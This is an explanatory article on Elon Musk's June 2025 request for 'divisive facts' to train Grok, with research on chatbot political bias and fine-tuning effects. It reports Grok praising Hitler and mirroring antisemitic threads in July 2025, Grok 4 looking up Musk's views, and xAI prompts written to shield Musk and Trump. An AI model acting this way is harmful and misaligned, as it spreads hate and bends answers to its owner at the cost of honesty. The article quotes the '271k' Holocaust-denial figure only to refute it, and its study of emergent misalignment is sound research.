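# Elon Musk's June 2025 request for "divisive facts" to train Grok

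## What Musk asked for, what prompted it, and what people sent

On 21 June 2025 Elon Musk asked users of X, the social network he owns, for "divisive facts for Grok training". Grok is a chatbot that Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, develops and runs on X, where anyone can publicly ask it questions. Musk described the facts he wanted as "things that are politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" and asked people to post them as replies. Reporters found that the replies included Holocaust denial and false claims about vaccines, tobacco smoke and Michelle Obama.

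The request was Musk's second announcement of the day about Grok's training. In the first, which Axios (2025) quoted in its AI+ newsletter, he wrote that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain on the result. He gave a reason: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data." A foundation model is a large model that has learned from a very large body of text, and from which a company then makes products such as chatbots. VentureBeat's *Musk's attempts to politicize his Grok AI are bad for users* (2025) took the remark as a dig at other companies' models, but "any" covers Grok too, and Musk had spent the week complaining about Grok. (The same article at one point has Musk promising to add "misinformation". The post had "missing information".)

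It is natural to read the two posts as a single plan, but nothing in their wording connects them. In one, Musk wrote about text that Grok would rewrite. In the other, he asked people for statements, without saying who would check them or at what point in training xAI would use them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* treats the posts as one plan. So does *Elon Musk Gives Antisemites a Chance to Rewrite History*, an article in the newsletter Weaponized, which describes Musk as announcing the rewrite and then quickly outsourcing it to his followers. xAI did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

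Grok came out in November 2023. Musk presented it as an alternative to chatbots he regards as left-leaning and promised that it would be "maximally truth-seeking". People on X tag @grok under a post, often to ask whether the post is accurate, and it usually answers in fewer than 450 characters. Its maker was called xAI in 2025. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and became SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI (Reuters, 2026, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*).

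### Where a company can change a model's politics

A chatbot's political lean can come from several stages of its development. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge body of writing. Most of what it can later state about the world comes from this stage, and so do its defaults. If the text overwhelmingly treats a claim as true, the model will tend to do the same. To change those defaults at their source, a developer has to change the text and train again. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her in 2022, called this route "fairly expensive" in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), though she didn't rule out xAI trying it.

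Fine-tuning starts from an existing model. In the common version, people grade the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the well-graded ones more likely. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but needs far less data and computing than starting over. If graders consistently marked down answers that relied on newspapers, the model would rely on newspapers less. Dan Neely, who runs the AI company Vermillio, told the CNN reporter Gold in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* that xAI would probably do something similar, adjusting weights and data labels around particular "problem areas". Axios also lists distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on what a larger one has learned and can bias the smaller model in the process. Musk's rewriting plan somewhat resembles distillation, since one version of Grok would write the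 text from which the next version learned.

xAI can also change the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that it places ahead of every conversation. This takes minutes and leaves the weights alone, but it can have a large effect. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes two examples from earlier that year. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, which xAI attributed to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt.

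Grok's answers also depend on what it looks up when responding. The Independent cites a researcher, Longpre, who explained that Grok 3 answers questions about the news by drawing on media outlets and popular X posts, so the choice and weighting of sources can skew the result. This matters for Musk's complaint because an answer that sounds like a newspaper may come from an article Grok has just retrieved, and cleaning up the pretraining text would not fix that.

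Musk didn't say whether "for Grok training" meant pretraining or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems the more sensible use, since a batch of one-line replies would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, but this is a guess about engineering that xAI didn't announce.

### The answer that annoyed Musk

The dispute began on 14 June 2025, when a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state representative in Minnesota, and her husband Mark, and badly wounded a second legislator and his wife. Within hours of the news, Musk posted that "the far left is murderously violent". When another user asked Grok why the left was so murderously violent, Grok replied that evidence did not support the claim. The man police accused of the shootings turned out to have a list of at least 45 targets, all Democrats.

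Three days later, on 17 June, a pseudonymous political account named Gunther Eagleman posted that support for "the violent Democrat Party" had collapsed. A user replied by asking Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025), Grok answered that "right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadly", giving as examples the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso. It qualified this by saying that left-wing violence was rising, especially during the 2020 protests, but was often less lethal because it targeted property. It added that reporting might be biased and that people define violence differently. It cited Reuters and the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

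Musk replied the same day. "Major fail, as this is objectively false," he wrote. "Grok is parroting legacy media." He added that he was working on it. His reply included no figures or source. Another user then asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, and Grok said it did not fully agree. This time it gave figures of 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths, which it attributed to CSIS, a Washington think tank, and a study in the scientific journal PNAS.

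People on Musk's side of politics kept complaining about Grok. An influential conservative account, @catturd, objected to its supposed liberal bias, and Musk replied that he wanted a version that relied less on mainstream media. On 21 June, somebody asked Grok what its next version would change. Grok answered that xAI would "aim to reduce content perceived as overly progressive", but this was a chatbot's guess, not evidence of what the company had planned. Musk posted his call for "divisive facts" later that day.

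Nobody at xAI has confirmed that the answer of 17 June led to the request, but the inference is strong. The request came only four days later, and both involved the same complaint, that Grok had learned from bad sources and somebody needed to correct them.

### What the counts of political violence show

Grok's answer was right, at least for the period the user had asked about. NPR reported in July that the same had held since at least 2001, in a story that also ran as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The most useful check is CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), published in September, in which two researchers analyzed 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between January 1994 and 4 July 2025. It counts both completed attacks and plots that the authorities broke up as "incidents",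 so a side can have many incidents and few deaths. The totals below come from that study, except for the number of right-wing incidents since 2016, which Axios' *Study: Left-wing terrorism outpaces far-right attacks* (2025) took from the same data.

| | Left-wing | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, 2016 to 4 July 2025 | 41 | 152 |
| Deaths, past decade | 13 | 112 |
| Incidents, first half of 2025 | 5 | 1 |
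| Deaths, first half of 2025 | 0 | 2 |

Over roughly the years in question, right-wing incidents outnumbered left-wing ones by nearly four to one, and right-wing attackers killed more than eight times as many people. Grok was also right that left-wing incidents had risen, from 1.3 a year in the 2000s to 4.0 a year between 2016 and 2024, and that they killed few people. This was partly because 20 of the 35 left-wing attacks in the past decade used arson or firebombs, sometimes at night against empty buildings. Gizmodo printed the figures in Grok's second reply without checking them. They don't match the CSIS totals, although they support the same conclusion.

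The third row of the table made headlines that autumn because left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones for the first time in more than 30 years. That would have been a fair objection to a claim about 2025, but it doesn't support Musk's reply, because the question covered everything since 2016 and six incidents in half a year are too few to support much of a conclusion. "Five is a really low case number," the extremism researcher Amy Cooter said in OPB's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* (2025), adding that almost any increase from such a low level looks like a big jump. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* warned that the CSIS report risked feeding false narratives. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* presents a later study of 556 individual far-left cases, which supports neither a simple surge nor a simple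 decline. The one right-wing incident of early 2025 was the murder of the Hortmans, after which Musk had blamed the far left.

If Musk has a case here, it depends on definitions. CSIS counts premeditated violence with a political aim, which includes some violence at protests. Its earlier brief, *Pushed to Extremes*, found that over half of the domestic terrorist incidents of 2021 happened around demonstrations in cities. But CSIS leaves out spontaneous rioting, so someone who counted every shop burned in the summer of 2020 as left-wing violence could get a very different number of incidents. The sorting by ideology is also debatable, since CSIS puts black nationalists on the left and violent misogynists on the right. Musk made none of these arguments, and Grok's original answer already included the caveat that definitions vary.

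The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* counts only deaths because they are harder to dispute. Its author concludes that incident counts are too ambiguous to compare, since it is unclear how to score a plotter whom police stop just before an attack against one who backs out at the last moment. The study covers 1975 to the end of 2025, so it includes the months after Grok's answer and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September. Four people independently sorted the killers by motive and agreed 95.7 percent of the time. Excluding the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Oklahoma City bombing, which would dominate the totals, right-wing attackers killed 195 people and left-wing attackers killed 68. (Oklahoma City was itself a right-wing attack that killed 168 people, so excluding it lowers the right-wing total.) The gap is narrower over the 51 years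 than over the past decade, but it is in the same direction.

### The replies

So the request grew out of a case in which Grok was right and Musk was wrong. Czopek found "numerous false statements" among the replies, including claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Fact-checkers had already addressed all of these claims. Axios reported Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories among the suggestions. The Weaponized article adds falsehoods about climate change and gender identity, and describes how the thread then began to fill with people who wanted the Holocaust removed from the historical record or its scale drastically reduced.

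According to Weaponized, the most common claim among the Holocaust deniers by far was that the Nazis killed about 271,000 Jews, not six million. Part of the number's appeal is that it comes from a real document. Full Fact's *Red Cross documents do not undermine official Holocaust death toll* (2019) traces it to a 1979 sheet with a total of 271,301. The sheet adds up death certificates that a registry office in the German town of Bad Arolsen issued for prisoners of 13 camps. The Nazis ran well over 1,200 sites of imprisonment and murder.

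Arolsen Archives, in the same town, helps the registry office find its evidence and has explained why such a total cannot be a death toll. Its *Fact check* deals with a later version of the document, from 1984, but the procedure is the same. The office issues a certificate only when a relative applies and enough paperwork survives to document the victim's death. Many victims had no surviving relative to apply, and for most there is no paperwork. The Nazis did not register the names of the Jews they murdered in the extermination camps, and they destroyed many of the records they did keep. The office does not handle deaths in ghettos, extermination camps or mass shootings, where most of the killing happened. According to Weaponized, about 2.7 million Jews died in killing centres and another 2 million in mass shootings.

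The number of certificates also keeps growing. It had reached 373,468 by December 1984, according to the Auschwitz Museum, about 100,000 more than on the 1979 sheet. Some of the increase may come from wider coverage, since the later figure includes all the concentration camps. But a real death toll would not rise by a third in five years, four decades after the war. Relatives still apply for certificates, and the office issues up to 1,000 new ones a year.

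By June 2025 the number was a slogan that people pasted under all kinds of posts, so its popularity in Musk's replies was not evidence that many people had researched it separately and reached the same result. *271k*, an entry in the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols, traces the claim to the West German far right of the 1950s, which falsely cited the Red Cross as saying that at most 300,000 Jews had died. Deniers say that Ernst Zündel, a fellow denier, found the registry document in the 1980s and used it unsuccessfully in his defence in a Canadian court. Around 2024, "271k" became popular on social media as antisemitic shorthand, including in joke images about pizzas.

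It is hard to say how typical these replies were. PolitiFact, as a fact-checker, was looking for falsehoods, and it labels its screenshots "a selection of the falsehoods". The Weaponized article is about antisemitism and quotes antisemitic replies. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of true and false replies, and the only indication of quantity is Czopek's word "numerous". None of these accounts mentions a true reply, though it would be odd if there were none. The evidence shows that false claims, including Holocaust denial, were easy to find in the thread, but not that most of the replies were false.

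## The arguments for and against the request

Musk never explained how "divisive facts" would improve Grok. His two posts of 21 June suggest an argument, though the wording below is a reconstruction and he might put it differently:

- Models that learn from uncorrected internet text pick up its errors and its political slant.
- Chatbots leave out some true statements because they offend people.
- Users of X know such statements and can supply them.
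- Training Grok on them would make it more truthful.

The evidence for a slant is good, but there is much less reason to think the request would correct it, and some experiments suggest the request could make Grok worse.

### The slant in the models

Musk could have cited research on his own company's models to support the request. A month earlier, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) described a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Respondents rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, behind OpenAI's.

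The Washington Post ran a similar test on newer models in June 2026, using questions designed by researchers. Each model had to answer in 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The percentages below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

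| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, may be the best evidence for Musk's side. Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", but half of the model's answers still contained only left-leaning arguments.

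Whether Grok counts as balanced depends on whether its answers are judged together or one at a time. Its one-sided answers are split nearly evenly between left and right, and Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". But someone who asks Grok a single question will usually get only one side, and Grok gave both sides less often than Claude did. The percentages fit a set of 30 questions, as in Hall's study. If there were 30, Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, too small a difference to show a lean. The Decoder points out that Grok took only the right-leaning side on trans rights, as Musk does, and infers that somebody had intervened on that topic. That may be true, but one match with Musk is weak evidence of it, because a third of Grok's answers took only the right-leaning side.

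*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) also found that Grok differed from other models. Eight models role-played 20 political dilemmas, and other models judged their responses on a scale from -100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged about -8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero isn't quite neutral on this scale, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer about +16. The other models therefore probably lean left by less than their scores suggest, and Grok leans further right.

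Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is alarmed by Musk's plans, grants that almost every model, Grok included, could be said to have "a slight liberal bias". He attributes the similarity between models to their shared training data, since "there is only one internet". *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined samples of the training data for three families of open models. Only about one in twenty pretraining documents had a political lean, but left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In two fine-tuning datasets, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the positions the models took (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A correlation across eight issues doesn't prove that the data caused the lean,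 and Grok was not among the models, but the findings are roughly what one would expect if Musk's complaint were right.

Musk complained about "garbage" and "errors", though, and an answer can be slanted without containing an error. Hall's example is the death penalty, where people can agree on the basic facts and still disagree because they care about different things. A model that argues only for abolition is one-sided, but its answer may contain no false sentence for a "divisive fact" to correct. In Hall's study, simply prompting the models to be neutral led to answers that raters found less biased and better.

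### Offensive truths

It's plausible that chatbots leave out some true things. In fine-tuning, people who grade answers will mark down offensive ones, and some of those will be true. Users would have trouble noticing the omissions, because nothing in an answer would point to them. Image generators have had a related problem, though it involved false history rather than withheld facts. Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025) reports that Google and Meta apparently tried to correct for a lack of diversity in their training images and ended up with generators that drew racially diverse Nazis.

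Looking for missing facts is reasonable. But Musk asked for statements that were true and offensive, and a statement can be both without giving a fair picture of its subject. Offence is also a poor guide to truth. Many falsehoods offend people, and Grok's accurate answer about political violence offended Musk.

A true statement can mislead. In an invented example, 90,000 of a town's 100,000 people have had a vaccine that cuts the risk of dying from a disease by 80 percent. An epidemic kills 1 percent of the unvaccinated, or 100 people, and 0.2 percent of the vaccinated, or 180 people. The statement "Most of the people who died were vaccinated" is then true, and somebody might post it as a fact that doctors would rather people didn't hear. Anyone who knows only that statement will suspect that the vaccine is useless or dangerous, yet at the unvaccinated death rate 1,000 people would have died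 instead of 280.

A fact-checker would have to rate the sentence as true. But a model that learned it without the vaccination rate could get worse at answering the question people care about, which is whether the vaccine works. Adding the vaccination rate and the death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people would fix this without deleting the sentence, but people are unlikely to supply those figures when asked for one-line replies.

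### X users as a source

A large crowd knows things that newspapers miss, and Musk would not have needed many good replies, because fine-tuning can work with little data (the experiments below use as few as 50 examples). If one reply in a thousand had been a true, important and neglected fact, the request might have been worthwhile.

But somebody would have had to find that reply. Musk didn't ask for evidence, name any reviewers or say what would happen when people disagreed, and the replies included the falsehoods described earlier. xAI may have meant to sort the replies afterwards, but using Grok to do so would have been circular, because the request was meant to correct Grok's supposed errors. With human reviewers, the result would have depended on whom xAI chose and which sources they trusted, and Musk's objection to Grok was about which sources to trust.

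The respondents were also self-selected, because only people who saw Musk's post and chose to answer it took part. "Politically incorrect" usually describes things that upset progressives, so a true statement that embarrassed the right would have met the "factually true" part of his definition but hardly the spirit of the "politically incorrect" part. Even if reviewers had removed every falsehood, the remaining statements would probably have leaned one way. Hall's team consulted the public in a much better way, since it had raters from both parties and could compare their judgments. Even so, Hall warns that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct.

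### Would the training make Grok more truthful?

Marcus called Musk's plan "straight out of 1984", after the novel in which a ruling party keeps rewriting the historical record. He also doubted that it would work, because there is too much text on the internet to correct by hand, automating the job to Musk's satisfaction would be hard, and a model trained on altered text might do worse on other tests. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, an AI company that competes with xAI, told Gold that retraining Grok to remove whatever Musk dislikes would be slow and expensive and would almost certainly make it worse, "because it would be removing a lot of data and adding in a bias." He added that most people want a model to do a task for them and don't want ideology repeated back to them.

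These are mainly objections to rewriting the whole corpus. Fine-tuning Grok on a few hundred replies would be cheap and wouldn't remove any data, so the objections about cost and lost text hardly apply. The more relevant worry is that, in experiments, training on a small, narrow set of examples changed a model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mentioned.

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests in which the code had security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and got the same result with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing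 a bank. Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training on cartoonishly wrong advice, and training on correct advice did none.

That suggests training on a thread full of falsehoods could be risky, but two other results in the paper are reassuring. The harmful training sets were written by models, and when Wang and colleagues used human-written text instead, they saw broad misbehaviour only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the damage from training on insecure code.

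Filtering out the false replies might not have prevented unintended changes in Grok. Betley's group reported in late 2025 that training on harmless material can also have strange effects. In one of their experiments, outdated bird names changed the identity that the model seemed to adopt. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested something closer to Musk's idea in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose and all factually defensible, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left.

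When the researchers asked "What do you think about [group]?", the original model never gave an extreme answer, but the model trained on right-leaning economics gave one 28 percent of the time. Asked about Black people, it attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences and played down discrimination. The left-leaning model, when asked for the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. No single training answer contained anything like this. Similarly, each item in a well-checked collection of "divisive facts" would be defensible, but the collection as a whole would be tilted.

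The team also trained a model on 50 advertisements for food supplements. Research supported every claim, but the advertisements emphasised whichever claims would sell the product. The model's score for how firmly it resists dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1. The salesman's tone may have caused the drop, so the experiment may not be a laboratory version of the vaccine example. Another model, trained on accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, scored 0.58.

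Ryan Cooper offered a more political explanation for such effects in The American Prospect. He argued that developers train models to be kind and honest, that this also produces "woke" answers, and that training against those answers brings out everything antisocial in the language at once. The economics experiment doesn't fit his explanation very well, because left-leaning material also made the model more extreme. A simpler explanation is that a model infers what sort of person would write its training answers and then answers other questions as that person would.

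The economics experiment gives little support to Frosst's forecast of a generally worse model, since scores on a standard set of school mathematics problems changed by no more than one percentage point. A model trained on outright pseudoscience lost 16 points, which is a reason to worry about unfiltered replies. The political effect was also smaller on another model and with more realistic training data. The average rightward shift was 0.04 on Google's Gemma-3, a smaller open model, compared with 0.19 on GPT-4.1. When Graham and colleagues mixed the right-leaning answers half and half with ordinary assistant data, a significant shift remained in only 2 of 10 subject areas, and a company preparing a real release would normally use much more ordinary data than that. Graham and colleagues also tested only models that don't reason at length before answering, whereas Musk described the next Grok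 as having "advanced reasoning". A batch of "divisive facts" might therefore have changed Grok very little if xAI had mixed it into a large training run, and quite a lot if xAI had fine-tuned on it alone.

The direction of any shift is also hard to predict. For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a researcher trained one copy of an open model to support coastal sports teams and another to support southern ones. The researcher expected a liberal model and a conservative one, but although both copies changed, neither became clearly liberal or conservative. Each occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original almost always gave 9. Each also often rated its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original gave 5.

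Training on uncontroversial truths might even have moved Grok away from Musk's politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can steer fine-tuning. They trained models of three sizes on each of four collections of true and false statements, such as school science and everyday facts, after removing the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and larger models usually leaned further left. On the topic of taxes, however, right-leaning statements scored higher.

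This doesn't prove that the left is right. Many political statements are about what should happen, such as that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens, and science facts can't establish whether they are true. Fulay and colleagues could not explain the lean. Differences in wording accounted for little of it except in one collection, and the models are small and old. Still, the result is awkward for Musk's argument, which assumes that a more truthful Grok would also lean left less.

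### Who should decide

An unnamed source told Gold that Musk's advisers had warned him that Grok "can't just be molded" into his own point of view, and that he understood. The experiments partly support this warning. A few hundred examples can shift a model's politics, but giving it a particular set of opinions without changing anything else is much harder.

David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, thinks the bigger dispute is over whether the law should require AI systems to be factual or leave developers free to tilt the answers towards their own politics. He told Gold to expect that fight to last many years. A legal duty to be factual would cover answers about vaccine deaths or the Holocaust fairly well, but it would do little about answers on the death penalty or true sentences that mislead by omission.

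Rumman Chowdhury would rather not depend on companies' good intentions. She told Axios that many of them were already discussing how to adjust their models' answers and that Musk was "just dumb enough to say the quiet part out loud". Because a few companies with their own incentives control the models, she suggested treating powerful models somewhat like utilities. That would weaken any single owner's control. But unlike electricity, a chatbot's answers can express opinions, and a regulator with power over them could acquire the influence that worries people about Musk.

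On 23 July 2025, a month after Musk's request, President Trump signed an order titled Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. As Vought (2025) explains in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, language models that agencies buy must be truthful and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. On a plain reading, secretly training a model on one-sided "divisive facts" would break that rule, while doing it openly might not. The order applies only to models the government buys, so it doesn't govern what Grok tells the public on X.

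Vought, who runs the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put these principles into their purchasing rules. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has issued a contract clause that takes effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops the ban on partisan judgments after complaints from industry and asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend it at any time. The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of 20 October makes compliance with the order mandatory and supplies standard contract language for enforcing it. Vought's guidance expires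 in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

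## The July 2025 instruction to be "politically incorrect"

xAI had been steering Grok's politics for months before Musk asked for "divisive facts". In February 2025 Business Insider described internal documents for xAI's "tutors", the people who rate Grok's answers for use in training. xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and gave them examples of bad answers. In one, Grok had said that racism against white people is possible but that its effects may differ from those on marginalized groups. According to xAI, the answer should have stayed "a hard yes". In the same month xAI changed Grok's system prompt to stop it saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Two days later it added the instruction about sources that accused the two of spreading misinformation, as The Verge recounts in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025). After the "white genocide"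 replies in May, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and which keeps a dated record of every change.

### The sequence in July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines to the public prompt instructing Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Such claims are close to Musk's description of "divisive facts", except that Grok would now have to find and check the facts itself.

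Grok had already given some ugly answers over the weekend, before the new lines appeared. It wrote that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at the big film studios and linked this to progressive themes in films. Its answers weren't consistently right-wing, as it also wrote that Trump's cuts to the weather service, which Musk had pushed, contributed to deaths in the Texas floods. The Verge noted that xAI might have made other changes without publishing them.

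By the morning of Tuesday 8 July, users were complaining of a rightward tilt. Grok had told one of them that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Later that day, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler as an effective leader and replied approvingly to antisemitic memes. Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI switched the bot off in the afternoon and deleted the "politically incorrect" line that night. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

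The line soon came back, but reports differ on when. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the Times reported that it returned on 15 July, after xAI had tried different instructions on 11 July. Those told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, a report on the company's 12 July apology, already quotes the line from a revised prompt. This version was slightly stricter, requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for politically incorrect claims.

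Some of the confusion arises because xAI's public repository holds separate prompts for different versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that by 11 July xAI had deleted the line from the prompt for the older Grok 3, but that the prompt for its new model, Grok 4, contained it. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it still there after further changes on 15 July. So the line was missing on X for a week at most, and there is no sign that xAI ever removed it from Grok 4.

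### xAI's explanation

With its apology, xAI published a technical account of 8 July, which the Dutch page *groks instructies* reproduces. The company wrote that at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that runs before the bot answers accidentally added old instructions to Grok's input. These stayed active for 16 hours and described Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for unashamed of unpopular opinions) and very sceptical of mainstream media.

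xAI then ran experiments in which it removed parts of the block to see which ones caused the trouble. It blamed three instructions:

- to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these instructions made Grok prioritize fitting in with a thread over its own values. If someone posted an antisemitic joke and tagged Grok, the instructions called for a reply in the same spirit. Grok's reply then became part of the thread, so its next reply had even more antisemitic content to match.

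xAI's explanation fits Musk's remark about compliance and the timing, since xAI first noticed the bad replies on the morning after the update. xAI did not include the 6 July line among the three it blamed. This is plausible, because that line required claims to be "well substantiated", and praise of Hitler is not. But Grok had both that line and the old instructions for most of 8 July, and xAI did not say whether the old instructions alone would have caused the same replies.

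xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That is true in the sense that nobody had to change Grok's weights for it to go wrong. But there was nothing about Hitler or Jews in the old instructions. Grok could write those posts only because of what it had learned in training, and a model with firmer training against hate speech might have refused to match the tone. In May it had already declared itself "skeptical" that the Nazis murdered about six million Jews, though the unauthorized prompt change of that month may have played a part.

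### The link to June

The evidence suggests that training on the replies to Musk's request did not cause Grok to praise Hitler, although the request had attracted Holocaust denial only 17 days earlier. xAI says that the problem affected only the bot on X, began with one overnight update and ended once it had removed the instructions. Damage from training would probably have appeared in other products that used the same model, and deleting a few lines of text would not have fixed it. Nobody has shown that xAI used the June replies for anything.

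xAI's account doesn't cover Grok's answer about Jewish film executives, which came soon after Musk had announced an improved Grok but before both the lines of 6 July and the faulty update. New training, an unpublished prompt or tendencies Grok already had could explain that answer.

Outsiders also have to take much of xAI's account on trust. The programmer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending the politically correct is not in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated the public repository by hand, so Grok could run on unpublished instructions, and by xAI's own account it did so on 8 July. The company's statement did not include the faulty code or the results of its experiments. xAI had also not published a system card for Grok 4, the document in which AI companies usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

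*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) presents a way to detect some hidden changes to a model from its answers alone. The method takes two batches of answers to the same questions and converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. It measures how similar the two batches are on average, then shuffles answers between them many times and measures again. If the shuffled batches are nearly always more alike than the real ones, something about the model has probably changed. In a trial with Grok 4's real system prompt, the method got all 50 comparisons right, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. But it needs answers from before the change, and it couldn't have shown whether xAI had changed the prompt or the weights, since retraining would also alter the answers.

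### Looking up Musk's opinion

Grok 4 drew on Musk's views more directly. When Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its reasoning. Users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this.

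xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Asked what it thinks, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk might have said. The wording of the question made a difference. When people asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a longer answer with arguments on both sides. A similar search explained an embarrassing reply about its surname. Grok has none, so it looked on the internet, found a viral meme about its own behaviour the week before and answered "MechaHitler".

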